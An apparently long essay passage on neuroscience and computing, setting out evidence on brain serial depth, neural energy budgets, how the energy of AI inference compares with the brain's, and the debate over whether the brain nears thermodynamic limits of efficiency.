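Feedback seems to matter for difficult pictures. Hanlin Tang and colleagues reported in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2018) that people could recognise objects that were less than 15% visible, but did much worse if a second image appeared soon afterwards and interrupted processing. Recordings from inside the human brain showed that it responded later to partly hidden objects than to whole ones. Artificial neural networks that passed signals in only one direction also performed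 poorly on partly hidden objects, and adding feedback connections restored much of their performance.

Kohitij Kar and colleagues found a similar delay in monkeys in 2019. They collected hundreds of pictures that monkeys and people recognised well but feedforward networks did not. In the monkeys' temporal cortex, enough information to identify the object appeared about 30 milliseconds later for these pictures than for ones the networks recognised well. Very deep feedforward networks and shallower networks with feedback both predicted the late activity better than ordinary feedforward networks did. The brain may therefore use feedback to get the effect of a few more layers, since 30 milliseconds is enough time for about three.

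More processing time does not always mean a longer chain of reasoning. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it over hundreds of steps. Liu and his colleagues proved that if the network removing the noise has a fixed depth, then under certain conditions the process can't solve any problem outside TC⁰, even with unlimited steps. The repeated steps refine an answer without adding much depth. The feedback in Tang's model worked by settling towards a stored pattern, which is more like looking something up than working it out.

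Deliberate thought is a better example of long chains of steps. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, and that a person given two tasks at once has to delay the second. Cannell puts the length of a mental event, such as taking in a word or a new view, at about 200 milliseconds. At that rate an hour of thought contains 18,000 events in a row, each long enough for a signal to pass through about 20 stages of neurons.

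A language model that writes out its reasoning works in much the same way. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass through its layers, so it can solve problems that a single pass can't. Liu and his colleagues cite an experiment on mathematics in which one long chain of reasoning did better than a vote among many shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens.

They also suggest that language models learn both quick methods that resemble memorising and slower, more general ones during training. A model with too little time to reason falls back on the quick methods. If brains do the same, that would fit the deadline version of Hubinger's argument, which predicts that people use stored answers mainly when they have to respond at once.

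### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister's estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second measures how many different things a person could do in a given time, not the brain's serial speed. Meister explained it to The Transmitter using a typist who could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second. Choosing one of 1,000 strings takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

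The full calculation starts with a fast typist, who types 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists do seem to rely on this predictability, because they slow down sharply when copying random letters.

Tasks that depend less on fast fingers give similar results. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied it for 5.5 seconds before starting. Specifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes about 65 bits, so he took in 11.8 bits a second. A record holder at memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards took 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits a second is a round figure for a fairly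 wide range.

Their figure for the senses comes from the eye. One cone, a light-sensitive cell used for colour vision, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has 6 million of them, for a total of 1.6 billion. The rate is lower at the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres and could carry 100 million bits a second at 50 spikes a second and 2 bits a spike. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a lower estimate of about 10 million, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. The gap between sight and behaviour is therefore between a millionfold and a hundred-millionfold, depending on where and how sight is measured.

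The dispute is mainly about what counts as behaviour. According to Xie and Alanwar, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit fits deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the neurons in the nervous system. Sauerbrei found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight", but he told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate.

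*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes the same gap using the Rubik's cube. The estimate counts the solver's choice of which face to turn but ignores the grip, the muscle movements and the corrections by touch needed to make the turn. Leaving these out makes sense for measuring the rate of choices, because they don't change the solution, but it makes less sense for measuring how much the brain computes.

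Throughput in bits is also a very poor guide to serial depth. Saying whether a picture contains an animal conveys at most 1 bit but takes about 15 stages. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing among 32 moves produces 5 bits, or about 0.03 bits a second, whether the choice took ten steps of reasoning or a thousand. Throughput can also rise without any change in depth. A chip serving 100 users generates up to 100 times as many words a second as it would for one user, but each user's text still depends on the same sequence of layers. A brain could produce 10 bits a second with fast neurons or slow ones, so that estimate gives little support to the claim that slow neurons shape what people learn.

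The estimate matters more for how long it takes to learn a large table, as in the multiplication example. The same limit may not apply to skills that people learn without conscious effort, depending on whether the objection about movement holds.

### Whether fast vision means the best possible depth

Cannell draws a much stronger conclusion from the speed of vision. He says that people do complex recognition and other mental tasks in 100 milliseconds to a second, or a dozen to a hundred steps, and that this shows the circuits people learn are "near depth optimal", meaning they use close to the fewest possible steps. Since the cortex uses similar circuitry for many purposes, he treats vision as evidence about the whole system. He then argues that no mind running on ordinary chips could think much faster than an artificial brain at the same clock rate, because brains already take so few steps.

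The brain recognises a picture in few sequential steps, but that doesn't show it uses the fewest possible. A large enough lookup table could answer any question about a picture in almost no steps, so a claim about the minimum only makes sense with a limit on the size of the circuit. Even with such a limit, nobody has proved how many steps it takes to recognise an animal.

AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, gives a rough comparison. It has eight layers of weights, and on a test with 1,000 categories, its five best guesses included the right one about 85% of the time. Cannell gives about 75% for untrained people on the same kind of test, and up to 95% for trained ones. Eight layers is about half the brain's 15 stages, and some of those stages process light in the eye or make the decision. So the brain's depth may well be within about a factor of two of what this task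 needs, which is decent support for Cannell's claim about quick vision.

The claim is much harder to justify for other kinds of thinking. Recognising a picture quickly is useful to an animal, and the visual system has few stages in which to do it. Someone who spends an afternoon on a proof faces no such deadline, so there is less pressure for the cortex to use the method with the fewest steps in a row. Cannell limits his claim to abilities that mattered in evolution and tasks where taking few steps in a row is useful, and he accepts that people are probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers. But his conclusion about fast minds would have to apply to much of the thinking that these limits exclude.

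Byrnes raised a different problem in reply to Cannell. There might be a way to process images that needs far fewer operations in total but has to do 1,000 of them in a row. At 10 milliseconds each, the brain would take ten seconds per image, which is too slow for evolution to have found a use for it. The brain's success with shallow circuits is therefore not evidence against such a method. AI researchers might have found it by now if it existed, but Byrnes doubted that their failure to find it settles much, because they took the idea of neural networks from the brain. He thought it plausible that long chains don't help much with images, but was less confident that the same is true of reasoning and planning.

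Cannell answered that long serial calculations make poor use of hardware. A purely serial machine handles one instruction at a time and often has to wait for data from distant parts of its memory, while a parallel machine of the same size can do far more work. This is a good reason not to build a large mind as a purely serial machine, but it is a weaker reply to Byrnes's suggestion of attaching a small, fast serial processor to a big parallel one, because the small processor could keep the little data it needs close by.

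Board games offer some evidence for Byrnes. Programs such as AlphaZero combine a network that judges positions with a search through possible future moves. Cannell himself estimates that a brain imagines at least ten times fewer positions per move than these programs do, and he suggests that it makes up for this by learning more from each. For the board game Hex, Liu and his colleagues cite results in which more search improved play at every level of training, and only programs that searched during the game reached perfect play. Part of that search can run in parallel, so it is not purely a long chain of serial steps. Still, search works better the more steps a player can take, and humans can take far fewer than machines.

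## Where the brain's energy goes

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the energy the body needs at rest, so an animal gains a lot if its brain uses energy efficiently. Hubinger's case for speed priors in living things assumes that this pressure to save energy is also a pressure to save time. Neuroscientists have worked out in some detail how the cortex uses energy, and their findings are good evidence of pressure to save energy but much weaker evidence that pressure to save time comes with it.

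### Counting sodium ions

A neuron at rest maintains a voltage across its membrane by pumping sodium ions out. When it fires or receives an excitatory signal, channels in the membrane open and sodium flows in, and the cell has to pump it out again. The pump runs on ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, and uses one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions it removes.

Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated how much energy rodent neurons use for electrical activity in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. For each process, they estimated how many sodium ions enter the cell and calculated how much ATP, the cell's fuel, is needed to remove them. They then multiplied by the number of synapses and the firing rate, which they assumed was 4 spikes a second. Spikes used 47% of the energy, and the currents that arriving signals cause in the receiving cells used 34%.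 Keeping cells charged at rest took 13%, and recycling glutamate, the main chemical that excites neurons, took 3%.

Attwell and Laughlin's estimate of the share of energy used by spikes was too high. The review *Synapses* explains that they based it on the squid giant axon, which wastes a lot of sodium because its sodium and potassium channels are open at the same time. They assumed that a spike uses four times the theoretical minimum of sodium, while *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* puts the figure at only 25% above the minimum. The newer budget in Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), *The metabolic costs of cognition*, attributes 9% of grey matter's energy use to spikes and 49% to synaptic transmission. Both uses still rise with the number of spikes, so the correction changes how a spike's energy is divided more than it changes how much energy the brain saves by firing rarely.

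### How few neurons can fire at once

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, asked how much firing the human cortex's energy supply can sustain. Human cortical neurons have longer branches than a rat's and more synapses, about 17,500 each by his count. He scaled up Attwell and Laughlin's energy estimates to account for these differences and got 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike.

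Brain scans show that the cortex consumes enough glucose to make 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. Experiments that block the sodium pump suggest that the pump uses about half of these, or 1.7 × 10²¹. Keeping all the cells charged at rest takes 1.3 × 10²¹ of that. This leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ a minute for spikes (calculated from less rounded figures), which is enough for each of the 19 billion neurons to fire an average of 0.16 times a second, or about once every six seconds.

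A neuron sending a strong signal might fire 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 a second. The cortex can support that rate in only

0.16 / 50 ≈ 1 in 312

of its neurons, even if all the others are silent.

Lennie's estimate is weak because the energy for spikes is the small remainder left after subtracting one large, uncertain number from another. If the pump uses 40% of the energy instead of 50%, the sustainable firing rate falls to 0.02 spikes a second, and if it uses 60%, the rate rises to 0.30. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* gives a figure that implies about 55%. Combining this with the lower estimates of axons' energy use published since 2003 roughly doubles Lennie's result to 0.3 spikes a second, or one strongly active neuron in 160. Lennie's own most generous assumptions give 0.94 spikes a second, or one in 53. The exact fraction of neurons that can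 be strongly active is therefore uncertain, but it is hard to get it above 2%.

He also checked this separately using glucose consumption in the visual cortex, one of the areas of the cortex that use the most energy. Consumption there rises by about 50% when people go from closed eyes to a flickering display. If the neurons were silent beforehand, that increase would supply enough energy for one neuron in 63 to fire strongly.

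### Sending a result costs more than working it out

Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, divided the energy differently. They counted as computation only the currents with which a neuron combines its inputs and reaches its threshold. Carrying the result to other neurons, by spikes along axons and the release of chemicals at synapses, counted as communication. In the version they published in 2021, computation takes about 0.1 watts and communication about 3.5 watts, which is 35 times as much. (These are watts of ATP. Roughly half the energy in the brain's glucose escapes as heat before it reaches ATP.)

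In Lennie's breakdown, sending one extra spike takes about as much energy as receiving it. The axon and the release and recycling of chemicals use 42% of a spike's energy, and dendrites and cell bodies use 58%, so the 35-fold difference doesn't apply to each extra spike. In Lennie's estimate for the cortex, all the spikes together use little more than half a watt. Most of Levy and Calvert's 3.5 watts must therefore go to things that Lennie counted elsewhere or left out, such as the long axons in the white matter and the charge that axons hold between spikes. Much of the energy used for communication goes to maintaining axons, whether or not they are carrying spikes.

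Levy and Calvert also considered how many inputs a neuron should combine before it fires. Each further input makes the result more reliable, but by less than the one before. If sending results took no energy, neurons would do best to fire after a few inputs. Because sending takes a lot of energy, they do better to combine more inputs first. The number that cortical neurons seem to use, in the low thousands, is close to the most energy-efficient number.

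In chips, too, moving data takes more energy than computing with it, and the imbalance is larger than in the brain. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a nanojoule), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. So a preference for doing a lot of computation on each piece of data before moving it wouldn't distinguish a brain's prior from a chip's.

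### Hard thinking costs little extra

Concentrating on a task barely changes how much energy the brain uses. Jamadar and colleagues put the increase over rest at about 5%. *The restless brain* gives a similar figure, often under 5%, and traces the observation to Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues more than fifty years earlier. Most of the increase comes from starting a task, and making the task harder adds only a little more.

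For a 20-watt brain, 5% is one watt. An hour of hard thought therefore adds 3,600 joules, less than one kilocalorie, to the 72,000 joules the brain would have used anyway. Energy use can rise much more in particular areas, such as the visual cortex, but other areas become less active during tasks, which offsets part of the rise.

The brain uses a lot of energy whatever it is doing, and additional thinking adds very little. Saving energy is therefore a poor reason to stop a chain of reasoning after ten steps instead of a thousand. Energy could still limit thinking because the brain's total supply hardly varies, so strong activity in one area leaves less for the rest. The main drawback of a thought may then be that it displaces other thoughts. Lennie suggested that this limited supply is one reason why brains need attention.

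Some of the other 95% goes to maintenance, but much of it goes to signals unrelated to the current task, including some that help store memories. Jamadar and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this background activity also keeps the brain ready to respond. A much quieter brain would use less energy but would respond slowly when a task began. If so, the brain uses energy all day to gain speed, the opposite of the link Hubinger had in mind.

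### Rare spikes, short wires and idle synapses

Even very sparse firing can carry a lot of information. If 3 neurons in a group of 1,000 are active, roughly the proportion Lennie estimates, they can form about 166 million different patterns, which is 27 bits, or 9 bits per active neuron. With 500 active, the group can carry about 995 bits, but only 2 per active neuron. A brain with many neurons but little energy should therefore use sparse firing. Lennie cites models in which the most energy-efficient share of active neurons is between 1% and 4%. By his figures, the brain has only enough energy for about a tenth of the cortex to work at even 3% at once.

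A third of a spike's energy goes to carrying it along 100 millimetres of axon, so each millimetre uses about 8 million ATP molecules. Delivering the spike to one synapse uses about 80,000 on average. One more millimetre of axon therefore uses as much energy as a hundred more synapses, which favours programs whose parts mostly communicate with their neighbours. The brain's wiring fits this, since most connections are local and the few long ones run mainly between hubs. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) note in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that these hub connections have the highest energy needs.

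Storage takes more energy than Hubinger's argument suggests. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) reports that as young brains gain and lose synapses, the energy used per synapse in a given region stays almost constant. In primate cortex it is 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules a second. That figure is the region's total energy use divided by its number of synapses, so it includes the energy used by the neurons they belong to. If all of that energy is attributed to the synapse, keeping a synapse for one second takes as much energy as sending it two or three spikes.

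By these figures, keeping the two-digit multiplication table in memory uses as much energy as three spikes a second, since its 140,000 bits fill about 34,000 synapses at 4.1 bits each. The 500-bit rule needs almost no storage but takes 19 more steps per answer. If each step takes 1,000 spikes, the extra steps take 19,000 spikes, enough energy to keep the table for about two hours, so storing the table saves energy for someone who uses it more often than once every two hours. If each step takes a million spikes, storing it saves energy for someone who uses it more often than once every two and a half months.

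The argument that storage takes little energy depends much more on how many synapses each memory uses, which is uncertain, than on the brain's energy budget. If each bit uses 100,000 synapses, the most pessimistic reading of Landauer's estimate of human memory, keeping the table takes as much energy as over a million spikes a second. Even if each step took a million spikes, the table would save energy only for someone who used it at least every 16 seconds.

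### Whether saving energy saves time

The energy a computation uses depends on how many neurons fire and how far their signals travel, and the time it takes depends on how many steps must happen in sequence. A lookup can use little of both, because a table may have thousands of entries while only the neurons for the matching entry fire. Hubinger's link between energy and speed holds in that case.

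It fails when a method gains speed by doing many things at once. In the example with five cups and 1,000 swaps, someone who follows the swaps in order moves two cups at each step, which makes 2,000 moves in 1,000 steps. The parallel method finishes in ten rounds, so it is a hundred times faster, but it needs 999 combinations, each of which has to track all five cups. That is about 5,000 moves, or two and a half times the work.

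Searching in parallel can also save time but use more energy. If one of 32 chess moves wins, a player who checks them one by one finds it after 16 or 17 checks on average and can then stop. A brain that checked all 32 at once would take about a thirtieth of the time needed to check every move in turn, but it would do nearly twice as much work as the one-by-one search does on average. Sending even a single signal faster can take more energy, because thicker axons carry spikes faster but have more membrane to recharge.

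The brain's high baseline power use provides a better defence of Hubinger's suggestion. Suppose one method solves a problem in 10 seconds with 1 watt above the 20-watt baseline, and another takes 5 seconds with 3 watts above it. The slow method uses 10 extra joules and the fast one 15. But if the baseline is included, the totals are 210 and 115 joules, so the fast method uses less energy. Including the baseline makes sense when the brain has something useful to do with the 5 seconds it saves, as a hunted animal's brain usually does. A resting animal's brain would use the baseline power during those seconds anyway.

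Pressure to save energy and pressure to save time both favour stored answers with sparse activity, but broad parallel calculation saves time while using more energy. The cortex can hold an enormous number of alternatives, but it doesn't have enough energy to keep many of them active at once.

### One reply, counted several ways

Energy per task is a better measure of efficiency than power alone, and companies have begun to publish it. Chiel and colleagues call brains by far the most energy-efficient computing devices known and point out that the largest supercomputer uses over a million times as much power as a brain, but the supercomputer isn't doing the same work as one person's brain.

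In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used by the machines that serve Google's Gemini assistant. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, which would run a 20-watt brain for 43 seconds. AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of that, and the rest went to ordinary processors and memory, idle machines held in reserve, and overheads such as cooling. In the most efficient data centres, the chips alone used 0.10 watt-hours.

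*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) instead modelled the energy use of large openly available models. It estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours for an ordinary query with about 300 tokens of output, and 3.91 for a query that needs 5,000 tokens, as reasoning models often do. It also cites a measurement of 7.45 watt-hours for DeepSeek-R1 on newer chips, where outputs averaged over 11,000 tokens.

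For comparison, suppose a person takes ten minutes to write a 200-word reply:

| What is counted | Energy (joules) | Time a 20-watt brain could run |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt, chips only | 360 | 18 seconds |
| Median Gemini prompt, whole data centre | 864 | 43 seconds |
| Ordinary query, Microsoft estimate | 1,116 | 56 seconds |
| Long reasoning query, Microsoft estimate | 14,076 | 12 minutes |
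| DeepSeek-R1 query, measured | 26,820 | 22 minutes |
| Person, extra energy of concentrating | 600 | 30 seconds |
| Person, whole brain | 12,000 | 10 minutes |
| Person, whole body at 100 watts | 60,000 | 50 minutes |

If the median Gemini prompt produces an equally good reply, the person's brain uses 14 times as much energy as the data centre, and the whole body 69 times as much. Counting only the extra energy of concentrating makes the person cheaper than the data centre. That last comparison is lopsided, though, because the AI figure includes idle machines and cooling while the human figure leaves out the resting brain. With like counted against like, AI uses less energy for a short reply, and a long reasoning query uses about as much as the writer's brain. (Google doesn't say how long its median reply is, so the match with 200 words is a guess.)

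The low AI figures also depend on serving many people at once. Oviedo and colleagues compare measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, adjusted to the same numerical precision. The model used about 1 watt-hour per query when it handled queries one at a time and about 0.05 watt-hours when it handled them in batches. A machine that served only one person, as a brain does, would lose most of that twentyfold saving.

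AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, use more energy. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, calculate that an agent's request takes 13 times the energy of an ordinary one, because agents' prompts have grown to a median of 68,000 tokens. Reusing stored results from earlier parts of the prompt reduces this to 4.8 times. If a job took 100 such requests, each at 4.8 times Google's median, it would use 115 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for almost six hours. The multiplier comes from a formula fitted to 13 models on one type of chip, so the total could easily be several times too high or too low.

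In their results, longer reasoning made models more accurate, but accuracy per joule was highest at a medium length. A data centre can give its chips to another user as soon as a model stops reasoning, so stopping early saves nearly all the energy that extra reasoning would have used. When a brain stops reasoning, its power use falls by about one watt. Saving energy is therefore a much stronger reason for the owner of an AI model to cut reasoning short than it is for a person.

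### The energy cost of learning

None of these figures includes training. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a human body running at 100 watts uses 22 megawatt-hours over 25 years, about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. The brain alone accounts for 4.4 megawatt-hours of that. Training larger models has taken thousands of megawatt-hours, at least dozens of times the whole-body figure.

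The comparison changes when training energy is divided among all users' prompts, because one training run serves everyone. A training run of one gigawatt-hour, spread over a billion prompts a day for a year, adds about 0.003 watt-hours to each prompt, roughly 1% of Google's median energy per prompt. A run of 100 gigawatt-hours would add 0.27 watt-hours, more than doubling that median.

People use far less energy to learn than large models do, but they can't copy what they have learned, so each person's learning serves only that person's work. Someone who learns for 25 years and then works for 40, at 2,000 hours a year, has time to write 480,000 ten-minute replies. Dividing the brain's energy use during those first 25 years among the replies adds 33,000 joules to each, nearly three times the energy the brain uses to write it. The learning totals for people and models exclude the evolution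 that prepared the brain and the energy people spent writing the text that models learn from.

### A price that keeps falling

The brain's energy use per task has probably changed little in thousands of years, while the energy AI uses per task changes every few months. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. But the median prompt isn't a fixed task, so part of the fall could reflect changes in what people ask and which model answers.

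Prices for fixed tasks show a similar trend. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a test of PhD-level science. Scoring 75% on it cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about four hundredths of a cent.

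Price is only a rough guide to energy use, because it also covers chips, staff and profit, and competition can lower it without saving any electricity. But if companies aren't selling at a loss, the price sets an upper limit on the energy used. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.04 cents buys 4 watt-hours, so answering one of those questions can't take more energy than a 20-watt brain uses in 12 minutes. In January 2025 the limit was 3 kilowatt-hours, which the brain would take more than six days to use.

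## The dispute over whether the brain is near the physical limits of efficiency

Estimates of the minimum energy needed to do the brain's work differ by a factor of about 100,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky put the brain's energy use at about a million times the physical limit. Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, puts it within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size.

The two were arguing about AI. If the limit is a million times lower, better hardware could take AI far beyond human level soon after AI reaches it. If the brain is already close to the limit, engineers will have made most of the possible improvements by the time their machines match it. The question bears on the brain's priors more narrowly, through Cannell's claim that a fixed energy budget forces a choice between a large memory and a fast one.

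### The Landauer limit

Erasing a bit means forcing something that could be in either of two states into one of them. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by taking in heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer (not the psychologist who estimated human memory) calculated the least heat as kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, that is

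1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Twenty watts is therefore enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If 10¹⁴ spikes cross synapses each second, that is enough for about 67 million erasures per crossing.

The brain's efficiency then depends on how many of those erasures a crossing needs. Yudkowsky's figure of six orders of magnitude would be right if a crossing needs about 67. Cannell's figure of one order of magnitude would be right if a crossing needs several million, or fewer erasures that each use more energy.

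The calculation also gives an upper limit on how much computing a brain can do, if each operation erases at least one bit. The physicists Carlsmith interviewed for his 2020 report generally expected the brain to need far less computing than this limit, which is partly why he thought its tasks were unlikely to need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. Cannell complained that Carlsmith had ignored the energy used by wires.

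### Three minimums

Cannell's case begins with reliability. A stored bit needs an energy barrier, E, between its two states to keep heat from flipping it. The chance of a flip is roughly e^(−E/kT). An electronvolt is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. With a barrier of 0.02 electronvolts, close to the Landauer limit, the bit is wrong about half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong once or twice in a hundred, and at 1 electronvolt about twice in 10¹⁷. A chip with 10 billion transistors running at a billion cycles a second makes up to 10¹⁹ switches a second, so it can't work reliably with much less than 1 electronvolt per bit, which is more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

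Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that pass a bit along by copying it. Each copy overwrites the tile's previous bit, which releases heat. Sending a bit takes roughly 100 femtojoules per millimetre at 1 electronvolt per tile, or about 10 at 0.1 electronvolts with elaborate error correction. Cannell's figures for the brain imply about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, carrying an average of 10 bits a second. He estimates that they need about 1 watt for reliable signals, or 0.1 watts for less reliable ones.

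Cannell's last energy minimum is for the synapse, which he treats as a device that multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength. If a signal consists of N particles, their number varies randomly by about √N, so the number of distinguishable levels also grows as √N. Eight bits of precision means 256 levels, which takes 256², or 65,536, particles. He rounds this to 100,000 charge carriers at about 0.1 electronvolts each. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.

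The wires and synapses together need at least 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell gives the brain a budget of 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times this minimum. With the usual figure of 20 watts, the brain uses 10 to 100 times the minimum, so "about one order of magnitude" relies on the upper ends of his estimates. He also accepts that a smaller brain would have shorter wires and could use less energy, so he states the limit for a brain of a given size.

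### How much work one synapse does

Yudkowsky objected to the synapse figure in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023). One spike releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules and lets thousands of ions into the next cell, and the cells then have to pump all of them back. Each of these movements is irreversible. He could not see how so much pumping could use close to the minimum energy needed to pass on a signal.

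Cannell answered that a synapse, besides passing on a signal, stores a strength, multiplies the signal by it and adjusts it in response to experience. He estimated that a digital circuit that did the same would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, each using at least 1 electronvolt, and that the wires between them would use about ten times as much energy as the transistors.

Cannell's answer depends heavily on the 8-bit figure. Each bit less of precision cuts the number of particles needed by a factor of four. At 4.7 bits, the highest of the estimates from spine sizes, about 680 particles would be enough, roughly a hundred times fewer than at 8 bits. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but he expects the few precise ones to account for most of the average energy. He also points out that artificial networks need more precision to learn than to run, because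 learning adds many small corrections to each weight.

That is a reason to store a synapse's strength precisely, but not to transmit it precisely with every spike. Real synapses don't transmit it that precisely, because neurotransmitter release is random and a single spike carries little information about the synapse's strength. At best, a synapse multiplies precisely on average over many spikes, and the energy for a precise multiplication should be spread over all of them.

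In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a pseudonymous critic called DaemonicSigil also objected that physics does not require multiplication to use analogue signals. A digital machine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and throws both away erases 16 bits, which requires at least about 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analogue version uses about 10,000. Cannell replied that no multiplier anyone could actually build comes close to the lower figure, because that figure leaves out the energy needed for reliability and wiring.

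Another commenter on the prize announcement compared the brain to a box of gas. Simulating the gas might take 10¹⁵ operations a second, but nobody would say that the gas performs them. Likewise, a multiplication may be a good model of a synapse without thought requiring it. Cannell said the same objection would apply to a GPU running a badly written program, and engineers still rate the GPU by what its hardware can do. That is a reasonable way to rate hardware, but it means his calculation estimates the minimum energy a device would need to do everything he attributes to a synapse, not the minimum that thinking requires.

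### Erasing a bit without wasting its energy

DaemonicSigil mainly argued that a machine doesn't have to turn the full 1 electronvolt into heat when it erases a bit. The bit needs a high energy barrier while it is in use, but the machine can then lower the barrier slowly and recover most of the energy.

*time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023), also by DaemonicSigil, tests this in a simulation. A particle sits in one of two outer states, which represent 0 and 1, with two high-energy states between them forming a wall. The procedure gradually lowers the energy of the middle states and raises that of the outer ones, until the particle has moved to the middle and can wander freely between the two states there. Then it gradually raises the energy of one middle state, until the particle is almost certain to be in the other. The procedure fails once in 10¹⁵ attempts and uses about 0.81 kT,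 a little more than the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT. Landauer's example leaves the wall in place and lifts the particle over it, which took about 20 kT in the same simulation.

The low-energy method took about 1,200 times as long as heat typically needs to move the particle between neighbouring states. DaemonicSigil suggested compensating for this slowness by running many erasing units in parallel, away from the part of the machine that computes.

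Cannell objected that the average energy over many erasures doesn't show how reliable each one is, and that moving the walls also requires reliable operations. DaemonicSigil replied that the failure rate applied to every attempt, and that the walls move the same way whatever the bit's value, so they create no new information to erase. This reply answers the objection about information, but it doesn't establish how much energy the machinery that moves the walls would use.

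Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing whose work both sides had cited, later commented on the simulation. He said his own higher figures were for conventional circuits, which discard a signal's energy. More complicated methods can in theory get closer to the Landauer limit by taking longer, but most analyses of them leave out the energy needed to run the controls.

Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues (2020), in *Refining Landauer's Stack*, help to explain why the two sides got such different numbers. They studied erasure by control signals that look the same when run backwards, as the clock pulses in ordinary computers do. With such signals, the least work to erase a random bit is about

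½ × ln(1/ε) × kT,

where ε is the chance of error. For one error in 10¹⁵ this is 17 kT, close to the 20 kT in the simulation of Landauer's example. Tens of kT is therefore a realistic price for clocked chips. Signals without that symmetry can avoid it, as DaemonicSigil's do. Neurons have no such clock, so the result doesn't settle what they have to pay.

### Wires

Unlike erasing a bit, moving one requires no minimum amount of energy. DaemonicSigil's example is a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had already made exceptions for light and for superconductors, which conduct without resistance. He considered both impractical inside a chip, because light needs components that are much too large and superconductors need extreme cooling. DaemonicSigil replied that these are engineering difficulties that future engineers may overcome.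 Cannell agreed that he should have written about "limits for conventional computation".

The dispute over ordinary wires was harder to settle. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, rejected the model of a wire as a row of tiles, each of which overwrites its bit with its neighbour's. A signal crosses a wire a tenth of a millimetre long in under a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), while a transistor takes perhaps 100 picoseconds to change the voltage at one end. The voltage therefore rises and falls along the whole wire together, so neighbouring tiles never hold different bits and no overwriting is needed.

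Byrnes used the standard equations instead. A wire and the metal around it store electric charge, and changing the wire's voltage means adding or removing some of it. The energy this takes is proportional to the square of the voltage. With his estimate of the charge stored, and a voltage of half a volt, it comes to

½ × 10 × 8.85 × 10⁻¹² × 0.5² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per metre,

or 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. (The half is there because a bit differs from the one before it only half the time.)

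This is almost the same as Cannell's lower figure, but for a different reason. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use one voltage for both because this is by far the easiest way to build them, so their wires use about 500,000 times more energy than necessary. Byrnes lists several possible fixes, including a tiny voltage converter beside each transistor and switches that work by mechanical contact. He thinks at least some are sound in principle but doesn't expect any soon.

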